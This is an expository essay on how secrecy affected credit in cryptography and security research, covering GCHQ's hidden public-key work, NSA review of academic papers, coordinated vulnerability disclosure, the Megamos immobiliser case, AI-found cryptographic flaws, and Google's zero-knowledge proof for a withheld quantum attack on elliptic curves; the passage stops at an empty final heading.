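Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University presented the idea of public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976, without a workable method. Their paper "New Directions in Cryptography", published that November, described the same key exchange method that Williamson had found. It also introduced digital signatures, which let the holder of a private key mark a message so that anyone can check who sent it.

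Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed in April 1977 with a scheme now called RSA after their initials. It is essentially Cocks's method, except that the sender can use a more convenient exponent than N. *A new kind of cipher* (Gardner, 1977) described it to readers of *Scientific American* that August, and the MIT group received 7,000 requests for copies of its report. Cocks learned of the rediscovery when he happened to read about it in the magazine one lunchtime.

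*Non-Secret Encryption*, an article by Bomgardner from the NSA's history office, retells a classified memo that Ellis wrote in September 1982 about meeting Diffie. They went to a pub in Cheltenham, where Diffie suddenly asked him how he had come to invent non-secret encryption, GCHQ's name for the technique. Ellis replied, "that is what you did. Who said I did?" Diffie suggested that Ellis and Cocks must be annoyed at seeing others get all the credit, and Ellis said he couldn't discuss such matters.

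The last ten years of secrecy seem to have protected very little. Singh says that by the mid-1980s GCHQ had nothing to lose by revealing the story and was about to do so in 1987. Then Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, published his memoir *Spycatcher*, and the embarrassment made GCHQ more cautious. GCHQ disclosed the work because Cocks was due to give a talk in December 1997 on newer work in public-key cryptography and expected to be asked whether he had been involved in the early days. Ellis died on 25 November. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, dates the release of Ellis's paper to 1 December, six days later.

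Ellis lost his chance of public credit partly because of a scandal over someone else's book. When an employer imposes secrecy, the person losing credit has no say in how long the secrecy lasts, and the employer loses little by extending it another year.

### How good the dates were

Cocks's report is dated 20 November 1973, more than three years before the MIT memo. It is less clear when Williamson devised his simpler scheme. Ellis says that Williamson thought of it long before writing it up, but the report Ellis cites is dated 10 August 1976. According to Bomgardner, Diffie and Hellman worked out their version, the key exchange, in about August 1976, so the documented dates are only weeks apart. Bomgardner also recounts that Ellis had read and assessed their conference paper before the date of Williamson's report, but that paper didn't contain the key exchange, so there is no reason to suspect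 copying.

GCHQ also held the records of its own staff's discovery, whereas the *Physical Review* had no stake in who discovered plutonium. An NSA memo of October 1976, written to assess the damage from Diffie and Hellman's work, provides some support for GCHQ's account. In it, Andrew Arenth attributed a public-key scheme based on the same mathematical difficulty to a top-secret paper that Williamson had written in 1974. The NSA is a close ally of GCHQ, but in 1976 it was not trying to win a public dispute over credit.

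The sealed reports established GCHQ's historical priority, and the people with most to lose accepted its account. Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, wrote a few months after the release that experts believed it. By April 1999 Diffie was ready to accept the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

### Who got the prizes

GCHQ's researchers did not share in the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, even after their work was disclosed in 1997. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman won the 2002 award, and Diffie and Hellman won in 2015. The judges can't simply have been unaware of GCHQ's work, and Cocks was alive for both awards. The algorithms' names haven't changed either. As Schneier predicted, nobody has started calling RSA "Cocks".

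The British recognition came later and mostly took a different form. In 2010 the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, named the GCHQ work a Milestone, an honour marked by a plaque where the work was done. The plaque's wording, given in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ trio honoured for their work on symmetric cryptography*, names all three men and says the principles "were kept secret until 1997." The IEEE's *Invention of Public-key Cryptography*, the proposal for the plaque, notes that public recognition had already gone to the later "re-discoveries" at Stanford and MIT.

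Cocks himself has received many honours. The Royal Society's *Clifford Cocks* lists honorary doctorates from Bristol, East Anglia and Birmingham, the 2014 Gold Medal of the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, and appointment in 2009 (2008 in other accounts) as a Companion of the Order of the Bath, a British state honour. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, elected him a Fellow in 2015. These aren't all rewards for the 1973 discovery. Cocks also served the government for more than 35 years, became GCHQ's chief mathematician, and found another important method, identity-based encryption, in 1998.

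Cocks also lived to receive his honors. Ellis had been dead for over twelve years when the plaque went up, and Williamson died in 2015. The NSA eventually inducted all three into its Hall of Honor, where Cocks said that "principal recognition should go to James Ellis." The NSA had already inducted Diffie in 2020.

### Whether the British deserved more

Singh calls the work of the three GCHQ researchers the greatest cryptographic breakthrough of the twentieth century. He considers it a tragedy that they were neglected, though he grants that the Americans deserve the praise they received.

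Schneier replies that GCHQ found the mathematics but never understood its significance. An army hands out keys down a chain of command, and its soldiers rarely need to talk securely to strangers. Businesses and private citizens do, and Schneier says the British thought of neither that problem nor digital signatures. He also says the British didn't see their method as a solution to key management, but he seems to be wrong about this. Ellis begins his history with the armed forces' trouble with key material, and Cocks says the purpose was to save money on sharing keys.

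Schneier has the stronger case on the wider use. Cocks admits that he "certainly did not foresee" where the technology would go, since hardly anyone outside government cared about cryptography in 1973. A book reviewer wrote more harshly in *Personal tales from the virtual crypt* (Times Higher Education) that the British may have invented the technology "but it was Americans who made it matter."

That may be a fair basis for a Turing Award, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to compensate researchers for secrecy. GCHQ's staff missed some uses of their discovery because they thought like a signals agency and had no outside readers to point those uses out. Their dated reports couldn't make up for the twenty years of papers that other people might have written if GCHQ had published the work.

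### Threats against the academics

The NSA regarded Diffie and Hellman's method as classified, though it accepted that they had invented it without access to secrets. In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the IEEE, which had published their papers and was about to hold a conference at Cornell University. He warned that publishing on cryptography might break arms export laws. Reporters from *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative.

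The letter still had effects. Landau recounts in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that Rivest stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper for a while on the advice of MIT's lawyers. At Stanford, Hellman asked the university's lawyer, who thought publication was legal but could promise only to defend him, not to pay his fine or go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present their own work at Cornell, but after talking to their families they let Hellman speak for them (Corrigan-Gibbs 2014). A long court case would have been worse for a new PhD than for a tenured professor. The students stood beside him on the stage so the audience could at least see whose work it was. As with Szilard's request to the graduate student Herbert Anderson in 1940, the burden of caution fell on people who were only starting to make a name.

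Hellman had earlier tried to be cautious by asking NSA staff which areas of research he should avoid. They wouldn't tell him, so a cryptographer who wanted to hold back dangerous results had no way of finding out which ones they were.

Hellman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that during the dispute he had thought, "Forget about what's right. Go with this", because he would never have more impact on society. He thinks he would still have done most of what he did, and he was probably right that the public needed encryption. But he was alarmed to find that he had first decided what he wanted and then looked for reasons.

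### The secrecy order on George Davida

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a legally binding secrecy order. His university applied for a patent on his encryption device in October 1977. Six months later, according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), the Patent Office forbade him to disclose its principles to anyone except federal agents, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reasons, end date or route of appeal. The government withdrew it in June 1978 after protests and press coverage.

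The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the order "a bureaucratic error", because the material had already appeared in the open literature. He rejected the complaint about academic freedom. He argued that an inventor who seeks a patent intends to share the idea only for profit, and that nobody could have issued a secrecy order if Davida had published in academic journals. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) records these remarks. Inman meant them as a defence, but they gave cryptographers a reason to publish quickly, before the government could review their work.

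The law behind the order did provide for compensation, which Szilard's young physicists never got. An inventor under a secrecy order could claim for the damage it caused and for any government use of the invention. The House committee found this right "more illusory than real." Defence agencies had requested over 41,000 orders in 40 years, but inventors had filed only 29 claims for compensation since 1945, ten of which were denied. The agencies held that an inventor had lost nothing if the government was the only possible customer and chose not to buy the invention. The argument was always about lost sales, and an academic's claim for lost citations would probably have failed.

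Davida's resistance to secrecy did not hurt his standing, and it became part of his reputation. Cipher's *Editor's Letter* (2025), marking his recent death, remembers him as a founder of the IEEE's Security and Privacy Symposium. UWM's *George Davida, professor emerit and pioneer in computer science, passed away* quotes a colleague who traces online banking and private email to his "win". That is a generous tribute from his own university, and many other people contributed to those technologies.

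### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman wanted a law letting the government restrict cryptographic research, but made no progress in Congress. He complained in public that while others feared the government had too much power over the field, "my concern is that the government has too little" (*Regulating Contested Reality*, Technology's Stories). In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members were mostly mathematicians and computer scientists, and included the NSA's general counsel.

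The group rejected compulsory review because its members, who had no security clearances, felt unable to judge how much secrecy the NSA needed, and because they thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a request. Under the plan they recommended in 1981, authors could send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would reply promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or comply.

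Wallerstein reports that about 46 papers had gone through the procedure by 1982. The NSA thought that two of them affected national security, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Landau counts 35 papers and says the agency suggested "minor changes" to two. Wallerstein estimated that the field had a few dozen researchers, who produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so on his figures the NSA saw a substantial share of them.

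Authors chose this restraint, and it required little of them. Because the review ran alongside the journal's own, they lost little or no time and kept the normal claim to priority. The review was therefore a weak test of their willingness to make sacrifices. Sending the NSA a copy of a paper is a much smaller sacrifice than suppressing your best result, and only two authors were even asked to make changes. MIT was already routinely sending the NSA its cryptography papers.

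Researchers earned no credit for submitting their papers to the NSA either. The Association for Computing Machinery, the leading society for computer scientists, encouraged authors to submit papers for review but, Landau notes, did not ask whether they had. Only the NSA had a complete list, so a hiring committee comparing two cryptographers couldn't have known which of them had cooperated. Even a public commendation from the NSA might not have helped a young academic much in 1982.

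Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the plan. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory. He also thought the NSA's legal position was weak, and cited a Justice Department memo that found the export rules unconstitutional where they restrained scientists from disclosing their own ideas. He argued that the public would gain far more from open research than the agency would lose, and that the NSA should do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others."

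Some of Davida's criticisms have held up. A panel advising the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American academic research, shared his view that the review could harm the field. He was wrong that the scheme would become compulsory, though perhaps his objections helped to prevent that. Researchers also faced pressure outside the scheme. In August 1980 the NSF had told Adleman that it would not pay for parts of his project, because the NSA wanted to fund them itself. Adleman refused NSA funding, fearing that the agency might classify the results. The NSF gave him the grant that December, on condition that he report anything that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days for a decision. An author who depended on such grants might reasonably have wondered how voluntary the review was.

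The NSA had its own doubts about the plan. It disliked the precedent and saw a danger in running security review at the same time as a journal's review. Its greatest worry was that a "blockbuster" paper, a radical breakthrough, might slip through and do serious damage, which seemed more likely as more researchers entered the field. The worry was sensible, because a voluntary scheme works least well for such a paper. An author gives up almost nothing by delaying a routine result but could lose a major discovery to a rival by delaying a blockbuster, and the plan offered nothing to make up for that loss.

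The review lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. He also found that foreign governments and others had adopted the academics' methods more slowly than he had feared, so the damage to intelligence was smaller than the NSA had predicted. By 2014 he was as worried about weak security in private computer systems as Hellman had been in the 1970s. Inman said that if he had the decision to make again, he would have wanted to know how quickly the academics could make their systems available.

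## Software flaws: credit for delaying publication

People who look for security flaws in software routinely keep dangerous findings out of print for a time, as Szilard asked physicists to do in 1939. In a practice called coordinated disclosure, they first tell whoever can fix the flaw, then publish after an agreed delay of weeks or months. They publish under their own names and get the credit.

Delaying publication gives a software company time to fix the flaw, which it can usually do, and after that there is little reason to keep the flaw secret. The NSA's review of cryptography papers had a different purpose, because the NSA could only ask an author to hide something.

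### How a disclosure works

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program or device that an attacker could exploit. The company or group of volunteers responsible for the product is usually called the vendor. A typical disclosure goes like this:

1. The finder reports the flaw to the vendor privately, with enough detail for the vendor to reproduce it.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report. If nobody answers, the finder can turn to an outside coordinator, such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.
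3. The finder sets a deadline for publication, counted from the date of the report.
4. The vendor writes a patch, which removes the flaw, and sends it to users.
5. The vendor publishes an advisory, a short notice that lists the affected versions and usually names the finder.
6. The finder publishes the technical details in a blog post, a talk or a conference paper.

The best-known deadline was set by Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used products. Under its old rule, described in Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch, and the team published the details 30 days after the patch came out. If the vendor released a patch on day 47, for example, the team published on day 77. If there was no patch by day 90, the team normally published anyway, though it sometimes allowed a short grace period.

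The team changed this rule in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would now publish 90 days after the report, whether or not the vendor had released a patch. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Silvanovich explains that AI lets attackers find flaws and work out what a patch repairs much faster, so the extra 30 days had stopped protecting users.

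The AI company Anthropic, which reports many flaws that its models find, is shortening the deadline it gives vendors. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from January 2027.

### Where the credit comes in

The advisory is often the first public credit a finder gets. Most significant flaws also receive a number in the CVE list, an international catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and a CVE record can name the finders. Many vendors pay cash bounties for reports. Academics can then turn the work into a conference paper, which counts towards jobs and promotion like any other.

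Finders get many of these rewards only if they delay publication. A vendor has little reason to pay for a flaw that is already public, and USENIX Security, one of the field's leading conferences, may reject a paper whose authors didn't tell the vendor first. Szilard wanted to compensate physicists for the sacrifice of withholding their results, whereas some of the ordinary rewards for finding software flaws depend on waiting to publish.

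The priority rule also changes slightly. Bounty programmes usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, so the date of the private report determines who gets paid. Project Zero has started to make those dates public. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of each report the team would publish the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, without technical details. Google did this mainly to get patches to users faster, but the list is also a public set of dated deposits. It creates a small attention hazard, since attackers can see from it which products have unpatched flaws.

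Delay can earn credit in this field because the danger is usually temporary. Once users have installed the patch, publishing the details does them little harm, so a finder can set a publication date in advance and lose only a few months. Other people can also check the finder's claim. The vendor has to reproduce the flaw to fix it, and after publication anyone with an old copy of the software can do the same. A virologist who says she destroyed a dangerous virus can't give others a similar way to check her claim.

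A short wait also limits the risk that someone else will publish first. Suppose one rival would take a year on average to find the same flaw, with random timing as in Heesen's model. The rival then has about a 22% chance of finding it during a 90-day wait and an 8% chance during a 30-day one. If AI cuts the rival's average to two months, those chances rise to 78% and 39%. Anthropic says it is seeing more of these rediscoveries as models improve, and gives this as a reason for its shorter deadlines.

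Even a few days can be too long to keep a flaw secret. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a Linux flaw that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim found in 2026. Kim agreed on a five-day embargo with the groups that distribute Linux so that they could prepare patches together, but other people who had found the flaw independently broke the embargo within hours.

### Megamos Crypto: a flaw that was hard to patch

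Megamos Crypto is a security system built into car keys. A chip in the key identifies itself to the car by radio, and the engine won't start without it. Many Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo models used it. In 2012 the researchers Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Barış Ege found weaknesses that let them start cars without the real key. They had become interested because the local police told them that thieves were sometimes stealing cars in ways nobody could explain (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2015, *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*).

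The researchers told the chip's maker, the Swiss firm EM Microelectronic, in November 2012 and planned to publish at USENIX Security the following August, which would have given the firm nine months. Communications of the ACM (2013) put the normal wait before publication at about six weeks for software and six months for hardware, and reported that EM reacted slowly.

The French company Thales had designed the algorithm, EM put it in a chip, the American firm Delphi built the chip into an immobiliser, and Volkswagen and others fitted the immobiliser to their cars. Volkswagen learned of the planned paper on 23 May 2013, less than three months before the conference. It asked the researchers to remove the sensitive details, and they refused. Garcia had moved to the University of Birmingham in February, so Volkswagen could sue in England.

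On 25 June the High Court in London granted an interim injunction, a temporary ban pending a full trial. According to York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*, the judge thought that Volkswagen or Thales would probably win at trial. The researchers had got the algorithm from a program sold by a Bulgarian company, and the claimants had questioned whether that program was legitimate. The judge accepted the value of academic free speech but weighed it against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars."

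Two specialists at Royal Holloway, Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson, criticised the decision because they thought the court had misunderstood both cryptography and the role of responsible disclosure, an older name for much the same practice. A Dutch court had taken the opposite view in 2008, when it let researchers from the same university, Radboud, publish flaws in a smart card used on public transport. The Bulgarian program also weakens Volkswagen's case. According to the security company Bitdefender, the researchers said the program had been online since 2009, so thieves could have studied it too.

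But Volkswagen's worry was reasonable. Nobody could send a patch to millions of car keys, and Verdult and colleagues say fixing the worst of the weaknesses would require completely redesigning the cipher. An ordinary deadline would have expired with most of the cars still exposed. Even Project Zero, which is strict about deadlines, has occasionally made exceptions for hardware.

### What the Megamos authors lost and kept

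Verdult and colleagues withdrew the paper and found another way to record the date of their work. In 2013 they posted a one-page notice with the heading "Historical claim" and a string of 128 characters. The string was a cryptographic hash, which a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the text. If they later released the file, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that they had written it by the time they posted the notice.

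This was a dated deposit that needed no journal or academy. But the hash matches only the exact original, and the version eventually published is a different file: it lacks one sentence and cites a web page accessed in December 2014. In practice USENIX could provide better evidence, since its reviewers had read and accepted the paper in 2013.

USENIX also let Verdult speak at the 2013 conference. According to the listing, marked "Presentation Only", he could not cover the technical core and would describe the background instead. Two years later, USENIX published the paper in a supplement to the 2013 proceedings, and Verdult and Garcia presented it in a special evening session. Verdult said the missing sentence explicitly described one component.

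The researchers therefore lost two years in which others could have cited and built on the paper, and had to defend a court case. They kept their acceptance and their place in the 2013 proceedings, though USENIX's reference for the paper gives the year as 2015. *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer* (Verdult and Garcia, 2015) described the work again in USENIX's magazine that December. The lawsuit probably made the paper better known, but few academics would choose to get attention by being sued.

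The authors chose to give EM nine months, and the court imposed the other two years of delay. The case is good evidence that a conference can preserve credit through a long delay. Because most of the delay was involuntary, it is weak evidence that researchers will accept one.

### What USENIX Security asks of authors

USENIX has since written much more of this into its rules. For the 2025 conference, it introduced new ethics guidelines and gave authors an extra page to discuss them, according to its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024). In 2026, it required every paper to include an appendix on ethics. Its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) asks authors to consider everyone the research or its publication could harm, and to explain why they decided to publish.

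Under the 2026 rules, researchers should also report a vulnerability as soon as they discover it. Authors must state whom they told and what happened. If they think reporting later would be better for the public, they must justify the delay, and USENIX may reject the paper if the argument is unconvincing. For flaws that affect many organisations, the guidelines suggest using a coordinator such as CISA, which might have helped with the long chain of companies behind Megamos.

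The conference normally expects authors to share their data and code, but USENIX accepts that some items may have to stay private, including exploits for unpatched flaws. Authors must explain what they are holding back and share the rest. A paper that justifiably withholds material can therefore earn the same acceptance as one that shares everything.

Papers can also stay under embargo after acceptance. USENIX (2026) let authors ask it to hold back the paper, abstract, title or list of authors until the conference opened on 12 August 2026. The earlier of the two submission deadlines was 26 August 2025, so a paper could stay hidden for almost a year. Its authors would have learned of their acceptance in December, and would by then have had both a dated record and a favourable judgment from experts, who had to keep the paper confidential. A sealed deposit usually separates these two parts of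 credit, disclosure and validation.

However, the embargo ended on the first day of the conference, and the rules allowed no extension for a flaw that was still dangerous. The guidelines sensibly tell researchers that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to publish at all, but a conference judges only submitted papers, so it has no obvious way to reward that choice. The conference's Internet Defense Prize, funded by Meta, wouldn't reward it either, because the prize goes to work that makes the internet more secure and requires a working prototype.

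The rules may be getting looser. In its preliminary call for 2027, USENIX only recommends the ethics appendix, though it still requires the appendix on sharing materials.

### HAWK and the RSA numbers: when there is no need to wait

Researchers have much less reason to delay if nobody uses the system they have broken. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) calls it experimental. HAWK's designers had entered it in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency, to choose new signature schemes.

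On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that roughly halves HAWK's effective key strength. Its model Claude Mythos Preview, then restricted to selected users, had found the attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that the result affects no system in use. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the model took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and that people mostly managed the project and checked the calculations.

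HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). The withdrawal served the purpose of a patch without requiring users to install anything. If someone had found the weakness after companies built HAWK into their products, replacing HAWK could have taken years.

NIST also runs its competition so that people will find such weaknesses in time. The Quantum Insider notes that researchers had broken several earlier candidates, one of them in about an hour on a laptop. The reviewers want attacks published, and the priority rule works well here. Anthropic released its code and, as Willison (2026) points out in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, the instructions its researchers had typed to the model. By contrast, Google's researchers that year withheld the details of a quantum attack on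 widely used cryptography.

The RSA results in the PostQuantum.com headline were also safe to announce. RSA-260 and RSA-896 are large numbers that the company RSA challenged anyone to split into two primes. Nobody uses them to protect messages. Whoever factors one can publish the two primes immediately, and anyone can multiply them to check the claim. The finder can keep the method secret, which would matter if the method threatened the much longer keys that people use.

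### Vendors who stall

Coordinated disclosure works only if vendors fix the flaws people report to them, and some are slow. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), a running list, shows how much their speed varies. FreeType, which makes software for displaying fonts, fixed one flaw on the day it heard about it. The chip designer Imagination took 101 days to fix another. On 3 November 2026, the list had six flaws still unfixed after their deadlines. Five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and Google had known about the oldest since March.

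Developers who are slow to fix a flaw aren't always stalling. Volunteers maintain much of the world's free software, and AI can now find flaws faster than they can repair them. By one count in 2026, Anthropic had found 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 free software projects, and the maintainers had patched 97. In November Anthropic gave the maintainers of projects with overdue serious flaws another 30 days. Vendors have also warned Project Zero that a very short deadline could push them to fix the flaws it reports ahead of worse ones.

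Other vendors threaten to sue. EFF, an American digital rights group, says the worst companies use computer crime and copyright laws to silence researchers. Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain who had faced legal risks. Some had abandoned projects or pulled talks, according to *Above the Parapets* (2026), the campaign group disclose.io's summary of the study. Others kept their flaws to themselves because they were afraid to report them. This silence leaves users exposed, because the vendor never learns of the flaw and an attacker may find it too, yet outsiders could easily mistake it for restraint.

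### Money for silence, and arguments over severity

Some bounty programmes forbid finders to publish without the vendor's permission, so a vendor could pay for a report, leave the flaw unfixed and prevent the finder from publishing a paper about it. More worryingly, three of the researchers whom Park and Thomas interviewed said people had offered them "life-changing money" for their collections of flaws and their silence, and sometimes the researchers couldn't tell who the buyers were. A scheme that pays scientists to withhold results would also need to make sure that somebody is fixing the problem.

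Finders also have a reason to exaggerate a flaw's severity, since bounties usually rise with severity and a frightening flaw makes a better talk. The vendor can easily test whether a flaw exists, but the potential damage is partly a matter of judgment, and the vendor has its own reasons to understate it. Project Zero avoids this dispute by giving every flaw the same number of days. Silvanovich reasons that severity affects how badly a flaw could hurt users, but not how likely an attacker is to find it. Under Anthropic's new rule, a vendor gains 15 days if it persuades Anthropic to downgrade a flaw from high to medium severity.

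## Google's 2026 quantum attack on elliptic curves: proof without the details

In March 2026, a team led by Google found a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography with far fewer resources. This cryptography protects Bitcoin, web traffic, messaging apps and electronic passports. The team published the resources the attack would need but kept the method secret. A researcher who reports a software flaw proves it by giving the vendor the details, but the team tried to prove this dangerous result without giving the details to anyone. It released a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic proof that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

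The secret lasted about two months. The team still got most of the credit, but one of its members decided that the secrecy had been a mistake.

### Anagrams, sealed notes and hashes

Scientists have long wanted to claim discoveries before they were ready to explain them. In 1610 Galileo sent out a jumble of 37 letters. Johannes Kepler tried to unscramble it and got a message about two moons of Mars. Galileo's actual sentence, in Latin, was about Saturn: "I have observed the highest planet to be triple." In 1676 Robert Hooke printed the letters *ceiiinosssttuv*. Two years later he explained that they stood for *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"), the law that a spring stretches in proportion to the pull on it.

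Each man could later show that he had had his idea when he sent out the letters. But nobody could have told from the anagrams that Hooke was right about springs and Galileo was wrong about Saturn, whose rings looked like two companions through his telescope. The anagrams were also weak evidence of what each man had known, because nearly the same letters can spell something else, as Kepler's attempt showed.

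A sealed note preserves a researcher's exact text. The Academy of Sciences in Paris has accepted such notes since the eighteenth century. In February 1940 Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician serving in the French army, sent it one about random motion. He killed himself that June as German troops closed in, and the Academy opened the note only in 2000. It contained a version of a formula that had meanwhile made Kiyosi Itô famous, and some textbooks now name the formula after both men. The Academy could vouch for the date while the note was sealed, but nobody knew whether the mathematics was any good until specialists read it.

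A cryptographic hash, like the one the Megamos researchers posted in 2013, also fixes the exact text. It can fail to hide a short text, because anyone can hash a guess and check for a match. In November 2026 the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson, who had advance notice of an unpublished paper from Anthropic, posted a hash of its title to prove that he knew it. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* how Michael DeBono then used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched, although the title was 19 words long. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding random characters to the title before hashing it.

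A hash can't show that the text is correct, so a committee would have to give credit on trust or wait for the author to publish.

### What the Google team announced

In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a number and the public key is a point on a curve. A rule defines how to "add" two points to get a third. To make a public key, a computer starts from a standard point and adds it to itself the number of times given by the private key, using shortcuts. An ordinary computer can't feasibly work back from the public key to the private one when the number is 256 bits long. A large quantum computer could do it with a method that Peter Shor published in 1994.

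Researchers measure the resources needed for such an attack mainly by counting qubits and Toffoli gates. A qubit is the quantum version of a bit. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so engineers plan to combine hundreds of them into one reliable logical qubit. A Toffoli gate is an operation that flips one qubit if two others are both 1. Each Toffoli gate takes a lot of resources to perform, so the number of them largely determines how long the attack takes.

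In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) announced two designs for a quantum attack on secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The best earlier design with a comparable gate count needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits.

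At about 15 microseconds per gate, 70 million gates take 18 minutes. An attacker could do half the work before seeing the victim's public key, which leaves about nine minutes. The network takes ten minutes on average to record a Bitcoin payment, so a thief might be able to redirect the payment before then. The attack would need nearly half a million physical qubits, and no such machine exists. The record in July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits.

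Some accounts give much smaller numbers. Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, begins by saying that the attack takes about 1,175 qubits and 2.6 million Toffoli gates. Those figures are for a single point addition, and the full attack needs 28 additions. The private key enters the calculation through two 256-bit numbers, which makes 512 possible additions. The team handles these in groups of 16 by looking up precomputed points in a table, which reduces the count to 32. It replaces the first of the 32 with a lookup and skips the last three by doing extra work on an ordinary computer.

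Each addition takes up to 2.7 million gates in the design with fewer qubits, plus three table lookups of 2^16 (65,536) gates each. The total is 28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 65,536), or about 81 million gates, which the team rounded up to 90 million. Controlling the lookups takes another 16 qubits, which raises the qubit count from 1,175 to 1,191. The other design uses 2.1 million gates per addition, so the same calculation gives a total of about 64 million.

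### Why the team hid the circuits

A quantum circuit is the full list of operations that a quantum computer would perform, and researchers normally publish theirs. Craig Gidney, the team member who found the more efficient method, had published his circuits for earlier attacks on RSA and meant to do so again. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he says that he found the method about a year before June 2026 and then met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing." He doesn't think a machine able to run the attack is likely within years, but he puts the chance above 10%. Some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise, and Gidney admits he was easy to persuade because he had always wanted to publish one.

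Babbush and colleagues give two reasons for publishing their estimate of the resources an attack needs. People who overestimate these resources will put off replacing their cryptography. An alarming estimate without evidence could itself do damage, since a cryptocurrency has value only while people trust it. A rumour that Bitcoin's keys were about to fail could move the price whether or not it was true.

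The Google team withheld the method because criminals or hostile states might one day use it. They compare this with coordinated disclosure, in which researchers often wait longer when a flaw is hard to fix. This flaw is very hard to fix because owners of a cryptocurrency would have to agree on new cryptography and then move their money to new keys, which people who have lost their old keys can't do. The team estimates that as many as 2.3 million bitcoins are dormant and vulnerable, and no waiting period would make publication safe for those coins.

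Google also presented the method as a model for others. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) say the company had consulted the US government and urge other research teams to do the same.

### How the proof works

Other researchers had suggested using zero-knowledge proofs to report security flaws, but had apparently tried this only on flaws that were already public. The team used software called SP1, which runs a program on a secret input and produces a short proof that the program ran correctly. For example, if the program adds two secret numbers and outputs 5, anyone can check the proof to confirm that the numbers add up to 5, but can't tell whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

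For the Google team, the secret input was a circuit for one point addition. The program did the following:

1. It calculated a hash of the circuit and published it, which committed the team to that exact circuit.
2. It used the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 test inputs that were in effect random.
3. It simulated the circuit on each input and checked that the answer was the correct point.
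4. It counted the qubits and gates and checked them against the limits the team had announced.

An ordinary computer can't simulate most large quantum circuits. It can simulate this one because point addition is ordinary arithmetic, and the quantum computer's advantage comes from doing that arithmetic on a huge number of inputs at once.

The second step stops the team from choosing easy tests, because any change to the circuit changes all the test inputs. It also makes it impractical to keep altering a faulty circuit until one version happens to pass. If a circuit gives wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test is at most 0.99^9024, or about 1 in 2^130, so even someone who tried a trillion versions would have practically no chance.

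A circuit that is right 99% of the time is good enough, because Shor's algorithm tolerates a few errors and an attacker can run it again.

The zero-knowledge proof provides a date and a good part of the validation without anyone having to read the secret, which is much more than an anagram or a sealed note can do.

### What the proof leaves open

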